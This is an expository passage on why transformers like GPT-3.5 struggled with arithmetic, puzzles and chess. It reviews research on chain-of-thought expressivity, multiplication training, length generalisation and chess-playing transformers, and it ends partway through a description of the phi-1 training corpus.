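Writing out only a few steps doesn't remove the limit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that writes only about log n tokens for an input of length n still can't solve problems outside TC⁰, the class that already limits a single pass. This is because there are so few possible chains of that length (2,048 for 11 steps with a vocabulary of two tokens) that a parallel circuit can check them all at once to find the one the model would have written.

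Longer chains make a large difference, as Merrill and Sabharwal showed.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any task that needs a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| About n² | Whether a network has a path from one point to another |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, including systems of linear equations |
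| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The match with P is exact because an ordinary computer can also simulate the transformer, by looping over all the earlier tokens each time it produces a new one. If P is smaller than NP, the transformer still cannot solve the general satisfiability problem for logical formulas in a reasonable time, but neither can any ordinary computer.

Li and colleagues similarly showed that a transformer with T written steps can carry out any circuit of T gates, even if its numerical precision is fixed. A few months before Merrill and Sabharwal, a team from Peking University had shown that written steps let transformers solve certain mathematical problems that they probably can't solve in a single pass.

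These theorems establish how many steps are enough, but much less is known about how many are necessary. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out the minimum for several tasks. According to the summary in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), multiplication, finding a median and telling odd counts from even ones need a number of steps at least proportional to n. Finding a path through a network without loops needs at least about E × log V steps for E links and V points. A network with 1,000 links and 100 points would therefore need at least several thousand steps, give or take a constant factor.

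However, these bounds apply to transformers in which each attention head reads a single position. Ordinary attention can count the flips of a light switch in a single layer, so the bound for telling odd counts from even ones doesn't apply to it. Still, Amiri and colleagues point out that real transformers seem to need written steps for both this task and multiplication, although both are in TC⁰. On these tasks, the restricted model may be a better guide to how real transformers behave than the less restricted one.

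### The five cups with the working written out

The last section followed five cups, ABCDE, through eight swaps. A model that writes down the order after each swap would produce this:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| 3 and 4 | BCDAE |
| 4 and 5 | BCDEA |
| 1 and 3 | DCBEA |
| 2 and 5 | DABEC |
| 1 and 4 | EABDC |
| 3 and 5 | EACDB |

If each letter and each separator takes one token, that is six tokens per swap and 48 in all. To write each letter, the model needs only the previous order and the next swap, so the same few layers work for a list of any length. But the chain shares the window with the list. At six tokens for each swap in the prompt and six for each order in the answer, about 170 swaps fit in 2,048 tokens, half as many as when the model answers immediately. GPT-3 didn't need the chain here, since 96 layers are probably enough to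 track any list that fits in the window, but the chain makes the task possible with much simpler weights.

He and colleagues trained small transformers on almost exactly this task, using the 60 orders of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. Four-layer models that wrote the order after every rearrangement were right every time, on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced these written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that never wrote intermediate steps lost track of the order after about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

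The same researchers found that a model that wrote down only every second order, or fewer, did no better than chance. Their theory doesn't explain this result, though they take it as support. Four layers can track 30 rearrangements in one pass, so combining two should have been easy. It's more likely that training didn't find weights that could do this.

The same doubt applies to their test of Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model. They described the task in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With its full chain, the model got 62% right after four rotations and only 29% after eight, even though it had enough room to write out all eight orientations. Without the chain, it never scored above 3%. A shortage of layers can't explain failure after only four rotations. The models also did no better without a chain on two easier versions of the task, which a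 fixed number of layers can solve at any length.

### Limited precision and very long chains

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs more bits per number as the chain grows, but real models store their numbers in 16 bits or fewer. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, removed most of this mismatch. Their transformer uses the same attention formula as GPT-3 and still works when its numbers are rounded to 16 bits, for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. However, the network has to grow with the length of the calculation. Doubling the length adds only a few layers, because the network stores each position in binary digits and finds the latest write to a cell by binary search.

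They also analysed a way to keep the context short. The model periodically writes a summary of the machine's tape, state and head position, then continues from that summary alone. The total number of tokens still depends on how long the calculation takes, but the context only has to be as large as the memory the calculation uses. A long search that needs little memory can therefore run in a small context window.

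To see whether models could learn to do this, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudoku puzzles by trial and error. The program fills in cells and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Six layers were enough with summaries, but without them a model of the same size did badly on chains approaching 16,000 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, as their theory suggested, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

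A 12-layer model trained only on puzzles with solutions of at most 4,096 tokens solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between one and nine million tokens. If a single wrong token is enough to ruin a solution, the model made at most about one error in every twelve million tokens. So errors don't have to accumulate quickly in a transformer, although this one solved only Sudoku and trained on 20 billion tokens of error-free working.

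### Is writing forwards the problem?

Some critics instead attributed the failures of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to autoregressive generation, in which a model writes one token at a time and can't go back to change any. *Loquacity and Visible Emotion* (2023), a study of ChatGPT as a policy adviser, suggests that this could explain some of the model's most glaring limitations. It cites Yann LeCun, who told an audience that "autoregressive LLMs are doomed".

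A well-known example comes from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4. The model answered incorrectly when asked how many prime numbers there are between 150 and 250, but gave the correct answer, 18, when asked to list the primes and then count them. To answer immediately, the model has to test about a hundred numbers and count the primes in a single pass through the network. Listing the primes first spreads the testing over many passes, so only the counting is left for the end.

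Bubeck and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for a short poem whose last sentence has the same words as the first in reverse order. GPT-4 began with an ordinary sentence, and reversing it produced nonsense. A person would try reversing a few opening sentences and discard the ones that don't work. Writing forwards doesn't prevent a model from doing this, as long as it drafts the poem before giving its answer, but GPT-4 didn't usually draft unless asked. The Sudoku models do much the same thing. They can't delete a token, but they can write that a guess has failed and return to an earlier position.

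### Can a transformer afford to imitate everything?

A more serious objection is that although a transformer can imitate any algorithm, the imitation may be inefficient. The standard example is tree search, which game-playing programs use to look ahead through possible moves and replies. DeepMind's engineers programmed tree search into AlphaZero by hand, and it runs efficiently on the hardware. To carry out the same search in writing, a transformer would have to use a highly parallel network to imitate a step-by-step machine, then use that machine to imitate an algorithm that could have run in parallel.

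Writing out every step wastes a lot of computation. GPT-3 does about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 350 billion per token. Suppose a game offers two moves at every turn and the program looks 20 turns ahead. The tree has about two million positions. If the model writes just one token for each, it needs about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, while an ordinary program could do the same search in a few million. The chain would also be about a thousand times longer than GPT-3's context window.

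Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, give the objection some theoretical support. They compare written chains with designs that feed the network's internal vectors back in without turning them into tokens. With written tokens, the number of steps grows with the total size of the computation. With vectors, it grows only with the longest sequence of steps that depend on one another, which in the game is 20. However, the network has to be large enough to hold a whole level of the tree at once, and each round involves more arithmetic. Written chains also let a model choose its tokens at random, so it can use sampling to estimate quantities that are too hard to compute exactly. But for parallel work, the choice of architecture can greatly change the number of steps needed, even when both designs can represent the answer. Merrill makes a similar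 point about chain of thought in Quanta Magazine, saying "it might not be the most economical way" around the limits of a single pass.

One reply to the objection is that people are inefficient too. They can hardly multiply two large matrices in their heads, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A more practical reply is that a model can write a short program and have an ordinary processor run it. That works well for arithmetic and search, but the objection still holds for the transformer, which is no longer doing the calculation.

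A network may also not need to imitate the search at all. AlphaZero's network plays strong Go even with the search switched off, because it has learned to recognise good moves directly. But it learned them from games in which the search chose the moves, so training still required the search. Recognising moves directly also helps only when the positions have patterns that a network can learn.

### What finite windows leave of universality

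The universality theorem assumes that the model can write forever. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that every real model has a fixed context window, so it can't literally be a universal computer. Neither can a laptop, because its memory is limited, so this alone is a weak objection. In practice, the working for a given task has to fit in the window, and someone has to be willing to pay for it. Summarizing earlier steps helps the working fit, but a program outside the model has to discard the old text, and the summary must contain everything the calculation still needs.

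The arithmetic problems that GPT-3.5 got wrong can easily be worked out within a 2,048-token window. A three-digit multiplication involves nine products of single digits and a handful of additions, which take perhaps a few hundred tokens. The logic puzzles are less clear-cut. Checking all 331,776 arrangements of the four-house puzzle one by one would take at least 162 times as many tokens as the window holds. A model that used each clue to rule out many arrangements at once, as people do, would need far fewer tokens.

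So once GPT-3.5 could write out its steps, premise 2 held for multiplication and probably for puzzles of this size. Its mistakes in those steps need another explanation. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their proofs don't show that a transformer can learn to use its steps well.

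## If suitable weights exist, does training find them?

Premise 3 is that training finds the weights that the data require. The theorems about what transformers can represent don't test this, because their proofs use weights constructed by hand. Even when suitable weights exist, training may produce a model that doesn't fit its training examples, or one that fits them but gives wrong answers to other questions. Researchers have found clear cases of both, and multiplication is the task they have studied most closely.

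### What GPT-3 learned from 1.8 million multiplications

Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on problems that included about four fifths of all possible multiplications up to sizes such as three digits by three. Three-digit multiplication is GPT-3.5's best-known failure, and this change of data was enough to fix it in a network of the same design.

GPT-3's continued failure on larger numbers is harder to explain. Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can in principle perform all the tasks they tested, so they looked for the cause in what the model had learned. They compared the model's written working with the correct working, step by step. Most single steps were right, but the model often failed to combine them, and early mistakes spread to later steps. The chains of partial calculations behind its correct answers had appeared much more often in the training data than those behind its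 wrong answers.

When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a problem size it hadn't trained on, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. Calculating the answer from that working would usually have given a wrong result. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers from its original training text, where calculations often appear with their results but rarely with the steps between. They concluded that transformers match familiar fragments of a calculation instead of learning the general procedure.

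They also proved a limit on long calculations. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a calculation that has gone wrong recovers by chance with probability at most c. As the number of steps grows, the chance of a correct answer falls to at most c/(c + ε), which is one in six if ε is 5% and c is 1%. But this limit applies to any system that makes errors at a fixed rate, and it doesn't explain why training left GPT-3 with a much higher error rate than the Sudoku models in the last section.

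### How training gets stuck on four-digit numbers

The clearest case of a model that fails to fit its own examples comes from four-digit multiplication. The schoolbook method for 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965 works through the answer from right to left:

| Digit of the answer, from the right | Products to add | Carry | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2nd | 1×1 + 3×5 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
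| 3rd | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 4th | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 5th | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 6th | 3×5 + 8×0 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 7th | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 8th | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The fourth digit depends on ten products, four in its own row and six through the carry. The running sum is useful because it contains everything from the earlier rows that is needed to compute the next one.

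In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a small transformer with two layers and four attention heads on 80,800 problems of this size, about 0.1% of the total. They wrote every number with its last digit first, so the model could produce the answer in the same order as the table. Trained on questions and answers alone, the model got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. It did equally badly on the problems in its training set, so it hadn't memorised them. Training on the examples 60 times instead of 13 made no difference, and neither did using a model with 12 layers and eight heads.

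The researchers then trained the same two-layer network on the same problems with the working written out. After each pass through the training set, they removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the questions and answers remained. The network then got 100% of new problems right without writing any working.

This is a counterexample to premise 3. The model's success proves that suitable weights existed. Ordinary training on the bare questions and answers didn't find them, even though they would have given a far lower loss on that data than the weights it did find.

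Training can miss suitable weights because gradient descent takes small steps from the current weights and doesn't compare them with a better setting far away. If a task needs two parts that are useful only together, neither may develop. In multiplication, for example, computing the products of digits and adding them up in a later layer are each useless without the other. Meanwhile, shortcuts for the easy digits lower the loss immediately.

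The order in which Bai and colleagues' model learned the digits fits this explanation. It quickly learned the first, second and eighth digits from the right, and later the third. It never learned the fourth to the seventh, even when they were the only digits left to improve. When the researchers changed one digit of the question at a time, the model's scores for the middle digits of the answer didn't respond to all the digits they should depend on. The successful model had learned to compute products of digit pairs in its first layer, store them at various positions in the text, and collect the ones it needed in its second. The researchers could read the running sum from its internal vectors much more accurately than from the failed model's.

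They used this finding to design another remedy. During training, they added a penalty whenever a simple formula applied to two of the attention heads failed to predict the running sum. With this penalty, the two-layer model reached 99% without training on any written working.

Neither remedy changed the architecture. Gradually removing the working changes the data and the order in which the model sees it, but the model still learns by predicting the next token. The extra penalty changes the training objective, but someone had to calculate the running sums it uses, so a defender of the data argument could count them as additional labels.

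The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training always fails on this task. Bai and colleagues write that larger models don't help, but they also cite a team whose two-billion-weight model reached 95% after further training. They describe this as a plateau, but it is far above 1%. GPT-3.5 was much larger than any model they trained, and it had also learned from varied text before anyone asked it to multiply.

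### Does the layout of the problem cause the difficulty?

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependency, where a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) replies that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a line. If each cell of a grid holds the product of one binary digit from each number, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells.

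Wei trained a network with just 321 weights to carry out one such step. The network applies the same rule to every cell and repeats it as often as necessary. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, it made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 digits. Wei also trained five other designs, including small transformers, on the same grids. They all learned the single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those in training.

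Since the examples and their layout were the same for all six designs, the architecture must have determined which ones learned a rule that works at every size. But the experiment is weaker evidence about language models, because Wei supplied much of the algorithm. The grid already contained the product of every pair of digits, and the training data gave the correct result of each step. The standard transformer in the comparison had only 6,625 weights.

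Wei also describes how another team raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9%. The team combined techniques such as reversing the digits of the answer, adding layers, starting with short problems and balancing the examples. Most of these change the data rather than the network, though the result holds only for numbers of a fixed length.

### Solutions that are hard to reach

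Transformers have trouble learning multiplication and other functions whose answer depends on every part of the input. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proposed a mathematical reason for this.

A function's average sensitivity is the number of bits in an input that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, averaged over all inputs of length n. It is 1 if the answer is the first bit, and about √n if the answer is the majority of the bits. Parity, the light-switch problem from the section on single passes, asks whether the number of ones is odd or even. Every flip changes the answer, so its average sensitivity is n.

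Attention works by averaging. When a head spreads its attention over a long input, changing one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to magnify this difference enough to determine the answer. It can do that with large weights or through layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector, but this also magnifies small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that even a minute random change to the weights ruins a transformer's answers on parity if the input is long enough. On average, the outputs change about as much as if every answer of +1 or −1 had become 0, which favours neither answer.

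Training therefore has to reach a very small region of good weights. If the region were wide, weights near it would already have a lower loss, and gradient descent could follow the falling loss towards the centre. For parity, weights close to a solution may do no better than distant ones. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much the outputs changed when they disturbed the weights slightly. The effect grew steadily with input length for parity, while for the less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude smaller and barely grew. On 25-bit parity, the effect rose sharply just as the loss dropped to zero.

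They also tested which functions transformers learn when the training data fit more than one. They trained models on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random functions of ten bits, then examined the models' outputs on the remaining inputs. The models consistently learned functions that were less sensitive than the real ones. So when the data fit several functions, the inductive bias of the architecture and training method determines which one the model learns.

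According to the theory, written steps help for another reason besides the extra depth. A model that writes down the running parity needs only the previous result and one new bit at each step, so the sensitivity of each step does not grow with input length. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the solutions then stayed easy to reach even for inputs of about 300 bits.

The middle digits of a product resemble parity, because changing almost any digit that feeds into them usually changes them. The theory therefore fits Bai and colleagues' results, but it doesn't cover them directly, because the proofs are about very long inputs, functions with a single output, and transformers that can use text both before and after each position, which GPT-3 can't. The proofs also describe where the solutions are without tracing how training moves through the weights. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision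 Adulteration*, a 2025 paper on a related search task, cites later work that extends the link between low sensitivity and easily reached solutions beyond functions of bits.

Parity also shows that the architecture matters. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a memory, learn it easily and then solve it correctly on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

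### When do transformers generalise to longer inputs?

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule for predicting length generalisation, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. The rule uses RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A RASP-L program can compare tokens, count them, and look up the token before or after a given one. It can't contain loops or do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

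According to their conjecture, a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single setting of the weights can solve the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can express the solution.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Only the third condition is about the corpus. The other two are about how well the task suits the architecture.

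A short program can count from one number to another, and models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of up to 100. The researchers found no short program for parity or ordinary addition, and models did no better than chance on these tasks once the test inputs were five or more tokens longer than those in training.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the format of the addition problems so that a short program would work. They labelled the digits with letters to show which ones belong together, writing 54 + 37 as "a5b4 + a3b7". They also tried giving the answer in reverse, as "b1a9", so that each carry was available when the model needed it. The hardest test used 50-digit sums in which a carry runs through every digit, as in 381 + 619.

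| Training examples | Longer sums with the longest carries |
|---|---|
| Labelled digits, answer in normal order | No generalisation |
| Labelled digits, answer reversed | Most runs perfect after training on sums of just over 40 digits |
| Labelled digits, answer in normal order, short and long carries equally common | Strong generalisation |

The network design was the same in all three cases, so the improvements came from the data alone. In the last case, the researchers kept the format the same too and changed only how often long carries occurred, because randomly chosen sums rarely contain any. The mix of lengths also matters. Models that learned to count from sequences of a single length didn't generalise at all, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) is subtitled "A Few Long Strings can Beat Many Short Ones".

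Written working helps only if each step is simple for a transformer. When the working included labels and a running result, most models trained on parity problems of up to about 35 bits could solve 50-bit ones. But when the task was to find the most frequent letter in a list, working that looks natural to a person made the results worse, because producing it took a longer program than solving the task directly. The format of the working may also be one reason it didn't help GPT-3 with larger multiplications in Dziri and colleagues' study.

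Zhou and colleagues didn't define RASP-L precisely enough to prove that a task has no program in it. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Huang, Yang and colleagues replaced RASP-L with a more exact language, which they applied to 17 simple patterns. They found programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to strings of 101 to 150 symbols on the 13 patterns with programs and failed on the four without. One of those four requires only remembering the last symbol that wasn't a filler.

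Every task tested lies within TC⁰, the class that limits what a transformer can compute in a single pass, so that limit doesn't explain why the transformer failed some tasks and not others. The LSTM, a type of recurrent network, does well on all 17 patterns without labels or reversed digits. For these tasks at least, another architecture generalises where the transformer doesn't.

Huang, Yang and colleagues also proved that an idealised learner will eventually generalise on tasks within their language. Among the transformers that fit every input up to half the maximum length, this learner picks the simplest, judged by measures such as the number of layers and the size of the weights. Real training sees only a sample of inputs and may not find the simplest solution, and the proof doesn't establish how long the training inputs have to be. Changing the architecture can also help with tasks outside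 such languages. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports improvements from repeating the same layers more times for longer problems.

### Combining skills the model already has

People often learn a complicated procedure by practising its parts and then putting them together. If transformers did the same, their training data wouldn't need examples of every combination. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training models with 150 million weights from scratch on several tasks and their parts.

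In one task, a model follows a trail through a list of made-up words. From the word "ab4fq" it must jump to the word that begins with "fq", and so on. At each word, it writes down the word to its right. The task's parts include copying a list, copying it backwards and following the trail without writing down the neighbours. The models learned every part perfectly, but they needed about a million examples to learn the whole task, roughly ten times as many as for all the parts together. Training on the parts alongside the whole task gave no significant benefit.

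The results were similar for multiplication, where the parts were addition and multiplying a number by a single digit. But models that had first learned the whole trail task learned one of its parts faster than models trained from scratch.

The training data did contain enough information to learn the trail task quickly. A simple search program worked out from one example how to combine the parts of the task, though it had the great advantage of being given those parts as ready-made operations. When Thomm and colleagues added penalties that made the middle layers predict intermediate results, a model with only 28 million weights learned the task from 300,000 examples. The larger model, trained on the same number of examples without these penalties, got nothing right. So changing the objective again greatly reduced the amount of data needed. The researchers also tried a variant of the architecture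 that repeats its layers, but didn't pursue it because the results were poor.

Thomm and colleagues also proved that on some datasets, models that memorise their examples when trained by gradient descent need vastly more data than the best possible learner. These datasets are based on problems that computer scientists believe are very hard to solve, and the proof does not show that ordinary tasks have this form.

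The models were trained only on these artificial tasks, so their results may underestimate how well a language model can combine operations. GPT-4 also got none of the trail problems right when given instructions and worked examples. OpenAI's later model o1-preview got 70% right when it had a description of the method and wrote out its steps. It could therefore combine operations on an unfamiliar task, but this comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from new data, a new objective or something else.

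*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proved that gradient descent finds suitable weights for some sequential tasks. The proof covers a one-layer transformer trained on examples that include every written step. One of the tasks is to follow one cup through a series of rearrangements of five cups, a version of the puzzle from earlier sections. Previous proofs about training had covered only tasks that a transformer could solve without written steps.

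How well the model generalises to longer problems depends on the task. If only one action leads from each state to any other, as with a dial that turns through six positions, a model trained on short problems can solve much longer ones. With the cups, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move a cup from the second place to the fourth. Because these rearrangements all have the same effect on that cup, it is harder for attention to focus on the relevant step, and the model can only solve problems up to a limited multiple of the training length.

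Huang, Wen and colleagues proved that the model can get past this limit by repeatedly solving problems twice as long as before and training on its written solutions, until it reaches the greatest length the setup allows. This fixes the problem through data in the broad sense, since the model generates the new examples itself.

### Is the corpus to blame?

Premise 3 is false as it stands, because ordinary training on four-digit multiplication missed weights that fitted the data much better. A weaker version is more plausible, namely that for most of these tasks, some set of training examples would lead a transformer to good weights. Examples whose written working was gradually removed during training did this for multiplication, and examples with labelled digits did it for addition. These experiments support the claim about GPT-3.5 if it is only that better examples could have fixed its arithmetic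 at a given size.

But the researchers who wrote those examples already knew the algorithm, and they adapted it to the way transformers work. A web page that gives a sum and its correct answer is accurate, but it's hard for a transformer to learn from because it leaves out the steps and puts the digits in an inconvenient order. Where a recurrent network generalises without specially prepared text, the transformer's need for it is also due to the architecture. The training objective contributes to the problem too, since an extra penalty worked almost as well as written steps.

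It's uncertain how much of this applies to GPT-3.5, because most of the experiments used small models that learned only one kind of task. The case for blaming the training data is strongest for three-digit multiplication, which GPT-3 mastered once it had enough examples. The case is weaker for longer numbers, because many of the problems GPT-3 was trained on already required every operation of the schoolbook method, yet it didn't learn to extend the method to longer numbers.

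## Which of GPT-3.5's weaknesses yielded to better training text alone?

GPT-3 learned three-digit multiplication once Dziri and colleagues trained it on enough examples, with no change to its architecture. If training data set GPT-3.5's limits, better text should have fixed other weaknesses too. The best-documented candidates are chess, short Python programs and small text puzzles such as ciphers. In most of these cases, something besides the text also changed, such as the model's size or a later stage of training.

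### The version of GPT-3.5 that could play chess

In 2023 ChatGPT was known for making illegal chess moves. That September, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Slatton (2023) reported that it beat the chess program Stockfish at level 4, lost to it at level 5 and never tried an illegal move. Slatton estimated its Elo rating at about 1800, the level of a good club player. Slatton had earlier tried to get GPT-4 to play at a level of about 1000 and failed completely, even with descriptions of the board and written reasoning.

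Other testers found much the same. The new model could beat the researcher Nicholas Carlini, while GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves. The blog post *Debunking the Chessboard* rated the new model at about 1750, though it found illegal moves in 16% of the games. The chat versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed much more easily. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* rated ChatGPT at around 1000, and only with the right prompt.

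Chess games in the training text can't fully explain why GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess so much better than GPT-4, because GPT-4 also learned from good games. The games may still have helped. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated above 1800, so GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct may well have learned from a similar collection. In *The Chess Transformer* (2020), GPT-2, an older model, began to produce plausible moves after further training on game records.

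Part of the difference seems to come from the chat setup. Willison (2024) describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight, in which GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was the only OpenAI model that didn't play chess terribly. Dynomight then added three examples of games and good replies to GPT-4o's prompt and made a few other changes, and GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. This is a problem for step 4 of the argument, which infers from GPT-3.5's failures that it lacked the right weights. GPT-4o evidently had weights that could play chess, but it still played badly with the usual prompts.

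Chat training can't be the whole explanation either. *Rauno's Shortform* cites another of Dynomight's findings, that the gap between base models (those without chat training) and chat models is much smaller among other companies' models. If every base model picked up chess from the web and chat training merely hid it, those base models should have played well. More likely, OpenAI's corpus contained more or better games, and chat training then made the skill harder to reach. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company hasn't published the corpus.

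### Learning chess from an engine's judgements

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a much cleaner experiment, with published data, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Stockfish looks ahead through possible continuations, and it spent 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single processor about 24 years.

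A transformer then learned to predict the estimates. It takes a line of text describing the board, followed by one candidate move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of the chance of winning, from 0% to 100%. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected chance of winning. Neither the program nor the network explicitly looks ahead at the opponent's replies.

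| Player | Rating against bots on Lichess | Chess puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1755 | 66.5% |
| Transformer with 9 million weights | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Transformer with 136 million weights | 2156 | 94.5% |
| Transformer with 270 million weights | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move | 2713 | 99.8% |

The smallest of these networks has about a twenty-thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, yet it outplayed GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Memorised positions can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Against people, the largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games, though Stockfish chose the move whenever both programs rated the game as almost certainly won. This kept the network from switching back and forth between winning plans.

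Premises 2 and 3 therefore both hold for chess. A fairly ordinary 16-layer transformer can play strong chess with the right weights, and training finds them. The result didn't depend on an unusual training objective either. When Ruoss and colleagues switched a 9-million-weight network to the loss that language models normally use, its puzzle score fell only from 82.0% to 80.6%.

But the training data were very different from web text. Ordinary game records contain the moves that people played, while Stockfish estimated the value of every possible move. A network that learned only Stockfish's best move in each position solved 65.7% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one that learned from all the estimates. Ruoss and colleagues' further tests suggest that most of this gap comes from the larger number of estimates. As with AlphaZero, the training depended on search, which Stockfish had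 done in advance. The same is true of the 15-layer network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), another transformer that plays at grandmaster level in a single pass.

The network's design mattered too. Among networks with the same number of weights, increasing the layers from two to sixteen raised the share of puzzles solved from 55% to 81%. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the chess-specific transformer in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) plays better than theirs at a similar size and with less computation. They don't know whether more data and larger networks would close the remaining gap to Stockfish or whether a new architecture would be needed.

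### What happens on unfamiliar boards

In an online debate about GPT-4, the commenter ws27a argued that predicting the next word can never produce a robust algorithm for chess. ws27a said that a chess engine can suggest legal moves indefinitely, while a GPT model will eventually make an illegal one if the game is unfamiliar enough, and that later versions would only take longer to do so.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a related prediction on a 270-million-weight transformer trained on Stockfish's best moves. They removed from the training data every position that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as a position with three white queens. They then tested the network on these positions and on stranger ones.

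| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than a game starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned more than familiar sequences of moves, because it usually found a legal move even with fifteen knights on the board. Its ability to choose the best move suffered much more than its ability to find a legal one. The comparison with Stockfish exaggerates this drop for shuffled starting positions, because many first moves there are about equally good. On puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces but only one good move, the network agreed with Stockfish 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles.

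Whole games showed a clearer loss of skill. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. It came last at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king and Black must capture them all. But against opponents on Lichess, it did as well at Chess960 as at ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so the shuffled pieces handicap them too.

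These results support part of ws27a's prediction. In the tournaments, 99.92% of the network's moves were legal in ordinary chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde. At those rates, if errors are independent, a player who makes 40 moves per game will make at least one illegal move in about 3% of ordinary games, 23% of Chess960 games and 81% of Horde games. Adding Horde games to the training data would probably lower the Horde figure. But pawns move by the same rules in ordinary chess and Horde, and a player who had fully learned those rules wouldn't need the extra examples.

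### phi-1 and the textbook approach

Writing short programs was one of GPT-3.5's weaknesses in OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of models' difficulty with code to their training text. Much of the code on the web depends on other files, sets up menus and constants, or buries its logic in long undocumented functions. A person would struggle to learn programming from it.

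The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, assembled a cleaner corpus in three parts:

1. GPT-4 rated the educational value of about 100,000 code samples, and a simple classifier trained on these ratings selected about 6 billion tokens of code from a much larger collection.
2. GPT-3.5 wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks. The researchers varied the topic and the intended reader in each prompt, because otherwise the model kept producing the same lessons.
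3. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 short exercises with solutions, 180 million tokens in all.

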